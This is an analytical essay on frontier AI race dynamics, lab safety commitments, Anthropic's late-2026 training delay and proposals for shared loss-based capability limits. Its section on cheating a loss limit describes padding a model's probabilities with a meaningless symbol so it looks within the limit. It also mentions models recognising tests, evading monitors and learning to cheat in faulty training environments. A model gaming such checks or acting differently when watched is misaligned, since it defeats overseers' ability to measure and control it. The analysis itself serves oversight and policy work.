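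Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / µ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e / µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε. The gain equals the expected loss, ε / n, when

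s = µ / (e × n)

If that comes to more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

The researchers also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ = 1, which means that capability and precautions can affect the score equally.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
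|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. Less obviously, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble that it wouldn't have if it thought it might be strong. When every team knows every team's capability, a leader that is ahead of the second team by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity. With enmity at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

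There are exceptions. The table shows that when enmity is 0.5, the risk is lower if teams know every team's capability than if they know only their own. Extra teams can also make the race safer if capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% for two teams to 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

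### Assumptions behind the danger

Later models change some of these conclusions. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues varied how long the race lasts. When one developer can achieve supremacy soon, those that ignore safety precautions tend to win, which harms society. When supremacy is a long way off, under some conditions society would benefit from more risk-taking, and forcing everyone to comply with safety rules would do harm. A limit on capability jumps could therefore be valuable in a short race but a mistake in a long one.

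Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reconsidered the finding that races are safer when teams know less about their rivals. In their model, the better performer doesn't always win. A race is more decisive if a small lead in performance brings a much larger chance of victory, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Teams that discover they are close in capability may cut back on safety, while teams that discover they are far apart may take more care. So ignorance isn't always safest, and publishing capability scores could help or hurt depending on what they reveal.

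*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every precaution slows a team down, and much of the danger it describes comes from that assumption. The assumption is partly realistic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others. These people can't improve the next model's capabilities while they do other work. But some safety work also makes a model more useful, since customers want one that does what they ask, and competition encourages such work.

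The assumption that only the winner matters is harder to defend. A company with the second-best model can still earn billions and retake the lead a few months later, so it has less reason to take extreme risks to be first. A trailing developer can also cause a disaster, which the original race model rules out. Both points could change if AI systems take over most AI research. A small lead might then let a company build its next model faster and extend its lead, which would bring the reward for being first closer to what Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

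None of these models includes the size of a jump in capability. They are relevant to limiting jumps only if making a large one trades safety for speed, and the evidence that large jumps are less safe is mixed.

### How short the leads are

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it was ahead of the best earlier public model by about four months of normal progress. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it, so Anthropic held the record alone for about a week at most. OpenAI must have been working on its model for months, so the two companies were probably close all along.

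If Anthropic had held Fable 5.2 back for two weeks and OpenAI had kept to its schedule, OpenAI would have set the record instead. The public would have faced nearly the same jump in capability a few days later.

A company acting alone can delay public access to a level of capability only until its competitors catch up. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and withholds its model for six months. If the runner-up releases a similar model after two months, the delay gives society only those two months, and the leader spends the other four behind its competitor. Anthropic has been willing to accept some disadvantage of this kind, for example when it withheld Mythos Preview, but few companies would do so for long.

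The typical lead is not much longer than in this example. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that frontier companies in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The US lead over China limits how long American companies could slow down, even if they all did so together. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead is much shorter than that, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If China refused one, the group would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

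Amodei seems to think a shorter slowdown would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei's argument that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with that much. A lead of 6 to 12 months can cover delays of a few weeks or months. Whether that lead is long enough depends on how hard alignment is, and the AI Futures Project is much more pessimistic about this than Amodei. It doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI that far surpasses people.

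RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspects, without giving figures, that Chinese developers are falling behind their American competitors because OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to train on their models' answers. If this is right, American companies have more time to spend on safety.

### What safety policies say about rivals

Competition has led Anthropic to weaken its safety commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

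Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, says a collective action problem makes restraint difficult. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

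It does make some promises that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
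| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or soon to have them, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no entry for a close race against a careless rival, which is where the race models predict the most danger. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to strongly consider a pause. The promises also require evidence about competitors that a company seldom has, as Anthropic admits. In mid-November, OpenAI's public model was level with Anthropic's, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed clear evidence of a lasting lead.

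In terms of the two-developer game, Anthropic is offering to take small steps if its rivals do the same or are too far behind to compete. An offer like this can sustain restraint over many rounds, but it can fail if each company waits for proof that the other has shown restraint first.

OpenAI's policy says it could lower its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025.

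The last condition prevents two companies that both have this rule from lowering their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 6. OpenAI could lower its own to 7. If the rival had the same rule, it could not use it to go below 6, because its safeguards would have to stay above OpenAI's. But a rival without the rule could go from 6 to 3, and OpenAI could then reduce its safeguards again if it met the other conditions.

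OpenAI may soon replace the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause. The existing version still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to classify Astra as the company's first model with a critical level of cyber security capability. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards, so the framework could still put the company at a disadvantage in a close race.

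Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its February 2025 framework, which it has since revised. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. This is reasonable for any one company, but if each makes its precautions depend on the others', they may all wait for someone else to accept the disadvantage of going first.

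### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would slow down in several ways without waiting for its rivals.

Anthropic's first measure is to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company needed time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Second, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. Third, Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training a model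 that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it internally for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic describes this waiting period as an experiment.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks their model understates the effect slightly. At a rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a six-week halt to all progress would forgo about 1.6 points, and a delay of two or three days would forgo about 0.1.

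The difference arises because Anthropic is postponing one training run while its research continues, so the run can use any methods its staff find in the meantime. Amodei and the AI Futures Project are also measuring different things. Releasing a product six weeks late could erase half of a three-month lead for Anthropic, even if the world reaches a dangerous level of capability only days later. If both are right, the delay sets one company back considerably and gives everyone else very little extra time, though the improvements in security and alignment may matter more than the time.

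The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it would apply to each new frontier model. The forecasters expect that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei recommends that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. All these estimates are medians of wide ranges. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait alone, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for everyone. The difference gives a rough idea of how much less a company will hold back when its competitors don't, although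 a first experiment might have been short anyway.

How the pause in general release affects the size of jumps depends on whether other developers also pause. If they keep releasing stronger models while Anthropic waits, its next release will be a smaller jump over what people already use. If they pause too, unreleased capability will build up, as it does under any hold on release.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause and that Anthropic would be risking its reputation for a very small gain. Anthropic hasn't added the measures to its formal policy, and on 2 December it still listed the July version as current. Amodei says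 he hopes to formalise the steps over time.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. This is only weak evidence against the simple claim that shareholders force AI companies to hurry, because the delay was short and investors may have thought it made a costly accident less likely. Nolan also mentions rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some experts thought the rumours were exaggerated, but traders who believed them would have had another reason to buy. Investors had just put $81 billion into the largest public offering on record, and they might react very differently to a year-long delay that let OpenAI take Anthropic's customers.

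OpenAI has also held back. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which OpenAI says put it at a competitive disadvantage. In the invented game, neither company would have done any of this. Most likely, the Hugging Face incident convinced the companies that carelessness could hurt them too, which has the same effect as adding a penalty for jumping. A short pause is also less risky when the main rival is dealing with problems of its own. Neither company has yet shown that it would accept a long delay while the other moved ahead.

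### The race to the top

Anthropic justifies competing by arguing that a careful company can change how its rivals behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its example can mean that companies need good practices to attract the best staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. He has sometimes seen customers and the media exert similar pressure.

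If this works, it changes the payoffs in the game, because a company that jumps loses good researchers and some customers. These losses could in principle add up to the penalty of 3 that makes a small step the better choice. That seems plausible for a practice like publishing test results, but less so for a delay of several months, because the company that doesn't wait may have a better model to offer both researchers and customers.

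Amodei concedes that the strategy involves "a real tension" because a company in the lead can do more to raise the others' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the approach despite many mistakes, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz answers that when Anthropic races towards extremely powerful AI to set a good example, it makes other companies race too. He believes Anthropic's own standards are still badly inadequate, so he doesn't think raising rivals to those standards justifies the extra speed. Amodei also admits that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, so Mowshowitz questions why Anthropic needs to lead. Mowshowitz finds the recruiting effect impressive but worries that candidates may praise a practice because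 they think it will help them get the job. He says that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but not always.

The history of safety policies gives some support to both views. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's first policy with similar frameworks within eight months. This fits Amodei's argument, though governments were pressing for such policies at the time and the two companies might have written them anyway. Later, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards in response to a rival, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Competition can evidently lead companies to loosen their commitments too. No developer has yet copied Anthropic's 14-day wait, but it is only days old.

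The strategy also depends on people believing that Anthropic is unusually responsible, and some of those whose opinion matters most no longer believe it. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. A company that loses its reputation for caution finds it harder to attract recruits and gives its rivals less reason to imitate it.

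The disagreement is about how much safer the leading company is than its rivals and how much it speeds them up, neither of which anyone has measured. RogerDearnaley illustrates the first with an 80% chance that AI turns out well if the safer company builds it first and a 60% chance if a rival does. On those figures, the chance is 60% if the safer company stops and 70% if it competes and wins half the time, so stopping alone looks worse. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and lowers the original 80% and 60% by 10 percentage points each, competing also gives a 60% chance, no better than stopping. If it lowers them by more, competing is worse than stopping.

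Every competitor can make the same calculation. Each company can believe that it is the most careful and that the others would do worse, which gives it a reason to keep going, even though at most one of them can be right about being the most careful.

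## Shared limits on the size and speed of steps

If every frontier developer had to obey the same limit, none would fall behind by holding back, and nobody would have to decide which was the most careful. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had called for such limits. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. Leicht still expects governments to try it, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

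### What a limit has to specify

A limit that several companies can follow has to answer five questions. The answers in this table are invented.

| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| What quantity is limited? | The finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) |
| What is the level? | 5 points above the best public model |
| What allows developers to go further? | Outside testers find that monitoring still catches 95% of planted misbehaviour |
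| Who checks? | Evaluators who work inside each company |
| What follows a breach? | A fine of 5% of revenue, and no use of the model |

Leaving one of these questions unanswered can make the other answers useless. A limit with no condition for going further is either a permanent cap or a pause that ends when somebody loses patience. If nobody checks compliance, or if violations carry no penalty, each company has to trust its rivals not to exceed the limit.

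Most current proposals temporarily cap the level that any developer may reach, rather than limiting the size of each step. A series of caps still restricts jumps at the frontier. Suppose developers may not go past 180 points until they reach one safety milestone, or past 190 until they reach another. No company can then go from 175 to 195 in one release, but a company at 150 could go straight to 179.

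### Pachocki's common limits

In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars.

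In November, Pachocki proposed that developers set those bars by agreeing on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key passage in full. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects the main current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as models improve.

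The proposal names one of its measurements and gives an example of the condition for going further, but it sets no level for the limit. An obvious candidate is a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, OpenAI's public models would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken nearly three years. Developers who wanted a limit there would have until about April 2027 to agree on it, and less time if it covered internal models.

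Pachocki names four difficulties. The easiest to fix is that companies' losses aren't comparable. Anthropic divides text into more fragments per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per fragment. Davidmanheim points out that a simple common limit would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have crossed a limit of 0.70 in 2024, while GPT-6.2 Astra still wouldn't have. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared set of test text.

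Testers also can't tell from a loss value which abilities to look for. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, either. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 37.5% of the removable loss if that minimum is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. This uncertainty makes it hard to decide how far apart to set successive limits. Larsen and colleagues believe AI should slow down now, so they aren't very worried by either problem, since both concern when to apply a limit.

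The remaining difficulty, that loss doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining, is more serious. Ivanov estimated its size using reasoning models with published weights. At a fixed pretraining loss, these models' ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of frontier models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, so a trend of 14 points a year would fall to about 7. Ivanov isn't sure that the result transfers, especially if later training became the only way to improve. Larsen and colleagues also think existing base models may be good enough for developers to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

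### How a company could cheat on loss

Larsen and colleagues add that a company could deliberately make a model's loss look worse. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Because −log 0 is infinite, the model's loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.65, which is past the limit. Its developer trains it to put 10% of its probability on a meaningless symbol that never occurs in real text. The probability of every real fragment falls to 90% of what it was, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. The measured loss is now about 0.755, so the model appears to be well within the limit. To use the model, the developer only has to set the software to ignore the symbol.

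To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether its loss drops suspiciously fast. Even honest changes could be hard to judge. For instance, a company might start training its models to predict several fragments at once and get a worse score on the old measure. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but only if the company isn't sabotaging its score on a known set of text.

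Larsen and colleagues conclude that the limit is incomplete and can be gamed, but would still be good to have if a reasonable third party adjudicated it. Pachocki doesn't name a third party. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the worst cheating and improve the standard over time. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused training methods, since a limit on loss alone creates an overhang.

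Setting the condition for going further is harder than choosing the measure. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Pachocki himself expects models to become better at recognising tests, so a new kind of monitor might pass its trials because the models behaved well while people were watching. Someone independent would have to decide whether the milestone had been met, because OpenAI would be a poor judge of its own monitor.

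On 30 November, OpenAI restated the idea in broader terms in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't suggest where this limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

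### Kaplan's several measures

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomes shared measures and wants above all to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. First, loss doesn't reflect later training, so a falling limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, companies can make a model's loss worse with almost no downside. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan believes is more likely to make models behave in ways people don't intend.

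His evidence for the last point comes from Anthropic's training. The company uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. It has evidence that faulty environments, which can reward cheating, helped cause some recent incidents. More training of this kind could produce models that are just as capable but less trustworthy.

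How much this matters depends on how much effort a limit on pretraining would shift to reinforcement learning. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to do reinforcement learning, so the limit might add only the staff and computation it freed. Larsen and colleagues treat the gap as a reason to add further limits later, not to reject this one. But if Kaplan is right about the relative risks, even a moderate shift could do harm before those limits are added.

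Kaplan would track pretraining loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The measure of evasion is the most useful addition because it relates directly to the condition Pachocki wants developers to meet. If a model can hide what it is doing from monitors, developers have a reason to stop regardless of its loss.

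Using several measures also requires a rule for combining them. If each of the three additional measures has an independent 10% chance of wrongly signalling danger, and one signal is enough to stop a developer, the chance of a needless stop is about 27%. Requiring all three to agree would let a company continue by gaming just one of them. A common limit on finished capability would also need tests that every company accepts. Anthropic's version of the ECI is unsuitable in its current form because most of its benchmarks are internal.

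Mowshowitz had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but that it hadn't named a concrete alternative. Kaplan's list of things to track partly answers him, but each item would still need a level before the list could serve as a limit.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei specifies which quantity to limit, and at what level, much more precisely than Pachocki does.

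How much the wait costs depends on how helpful the new model is. If researchers with the new model would work g times as fast as they do with the old one, a wait of w days costs them

w × (g − 1)

days of work at the old speed. A model that makes research 10% faster has g = 1.1, so a 75-day wait costs 7.5 days and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted costs about a day and a half. With g = 3, the costs are 150 days and 28 days. The rule therefore does little while AI contributes little to research and a great deal once it contributes a lot, without anyone having to agree beforehand on when that will happen.

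The waiting period doesn't restrict the size of a step. It would be equally long for a model 2 points ahead of its predecessor and a model 20 points ahead. It also ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything by then. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks his measures could work alongside the waiting period, and their results could in principle determine whether it should end or continue.

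Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. He opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own, and thinks states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that liability is enough on its own. His doubt seems right for the largest risks, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

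### Embedded evaluators

These limits would not be credible if each company checked its own compliance. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor figures such as the share of research that AI does. Evaluators with this access could catch the trick with the meaningless symbol, which someone who saw only the final loss could not.

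Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's October assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of what close access can achieve. Anthropic redacted some material, but METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on that material, and it was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It also listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

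An arrangement like this could be used to check compliance with a limit, since the public needs to know only whether a company is below the limit, not how it trains its models. But Anthropic chose to give METR access. An evaluator that depends on an invitation may hesitate to report a breach, and it can't order anyone to stop. A law could fix both problems by giving evaluators a right of access and having them report to a regulator that can order a company to stop.

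### What present rules require

None of the three best-known sets of rules for frontier developers limits the size of a step.

| Rules | Whom they cover | Main duties | Limit on step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it. Its safety chapter is for models with systemic risk, normally those above 10^25 operations | Assess risks, go ahead only if they are acceptable, report to the EU's AI Office | None, but a stronger model needs fuller testing |
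| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, also with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |

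The EU's Code comes closest to a shared limit on the size of steps. A company that signs it defines levels of risk for its models and agrees to continue developing or selling a model only if the risk is acceptable by its own criteria. This is a capability threshold that the company helps to choose. But the Code also compares new models with old ones. A developer can skip independent outside evaluation if it foresees no new kind of danger and the new model scores no higher than an earlier one that qualifies as safe. A clearly stronger model has to go through the full process, which is the same whether the model scores 3 points higher or 30 points higher.

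The American laws rely mainly on disclosure. California also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including some models they never release, and to send summaries to a state office. A developer can still make a very large jump in capability if it publishes its framework, follows it and reports what the law requires.

All these rules use training computation to decide which models they cover. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers were turning to other ways to improve models, such as having them reason for longer when they answer, which could undermine laws aimed at the scale of pretraining. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so some models that advanced the frontier may fall outside the duties California attaches to each new frontier model.

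The penalties also differ widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's access to the market. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Only a fine of that size could plausibly outweigh what a frontier developer would gain by releasing a much stronger model first.

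The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026 doesn't appear to limit steps either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes it as an agreement by AI companies to establish standards and best practices for safety, and suggests that a discussion of perplexity could further those goals. He would have little need to suggest this if the Accord already set a limit. Amodei says the Accord advocated measures similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry.

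### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree on a limit among themselves may be breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to keep better products off the market looks like one. Such a promise would be hard to defend on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because competitors can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

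A company may legally slow down alone, even if it can see its rivals doing the same, and companies may jointly ask the government for regulation. The legal risk begins when they agree with each other to slow down. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Showing that the leaders held similar opinions probably won't be enough to prove this. But if the companies signed a commitment not to train models below a certain loss, future plaintiffs could use it as written evidence of an agreement.

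This affects how developers can word a limit. Pachocki asks for an "industry standard". In Kaplan's restatement, each lab would individually adopt and commit to common limits. That is legally safer, but a company that has only announced its own policy can change it at any time, and its rivals have less reason to rely on it.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman thought safety work could proceed without one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question on the subject. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

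They disagree partly because the companies could discuss very different things. Sharing a method for testing models restrains nobody's sales, so Altman is probably right that such work can go ahead. Agreeing to withhold a model would restrain sales, and a private customer could sue even if a regulator had issued guidance. An antitrust exemption broad enough to cover agreed delays could also help the leading companies keep out newcomers or agree to raise prices. If a law set the limit instead, most of the problem would disappear, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other.

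### Whether the limit has to be international

American law can't bind a developer in China. The AI Futures Project thinks a long slowdown is needed and an international agreement is probably necessary, but it suggests that the United States might do well to start with its own rules and then try to expand them. It argues that these rules would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from (a practice called distillation) and worse algorithms and models to steal.

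The size of that effect matters a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose American developers are 10.5 points ahead, or nine months of progress at 14 points a year. If they go at half speed for a year, they gain 7 points.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American models | Chinese gain in the year | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 points | 3.5 points |
| Half | 10.5 points | 7 points |
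| All | 7 points | 10.5 points |

Nobody has measured the share, and it could fall as Chinese developers do more of their own research. Unless it is close to 100%, the United States can't continue at half speed for many years without losing its lead. This is why the AI Futures Project wants domestic rules to grow into an agreement.

Amodei is more willing to act without one. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together while the United States seeks coordination with China on safety and keeps its chip export controls. These controls lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more time to be careful, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards an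 incident hotline with China. A hotline can help after an accident, but it doesn't commit either country to a limit.

If the AI Futures Project is right that safety needs many years of slower progress, a limit that leaves China out will fail however well the United States enforces it.

### What verification would need

Countries that don't trust each other would need a way to detect cheating. Chips are the obvious thing to inspect, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them.

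Yonadav Shavit described one scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. Each developer would keep detailed enough records of its training runs for inspectors to confirm that those runs had produced the snapshots. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large run.

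Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a share f of a country's chips has taken part in forbidden training and inspectors check k chips at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of chips are involved, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But the formula assumes that inspectors can choose from all the chips. They can't choose chips in a secret data centre, so tracking the supply matters more than adding inspections. The Chip Security Act, one of the American bills that Amodei supports, would help a little by requiring a way to verify where exported chips are.

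Better algorithms make the inspectors' task harder each year. If efficiency improves sixfold annually, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. Inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips, but Shavit's scheme was designed for large training runs.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are allowed to do. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the work that a limit on research computation should restrict in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that would slow progress, that companies couldn't escape by relabelling their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three criteria, but they prefer a narrower definition so that companies can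 still use computation for safety research and for serving customers. They would count doubtful cases as capability work.

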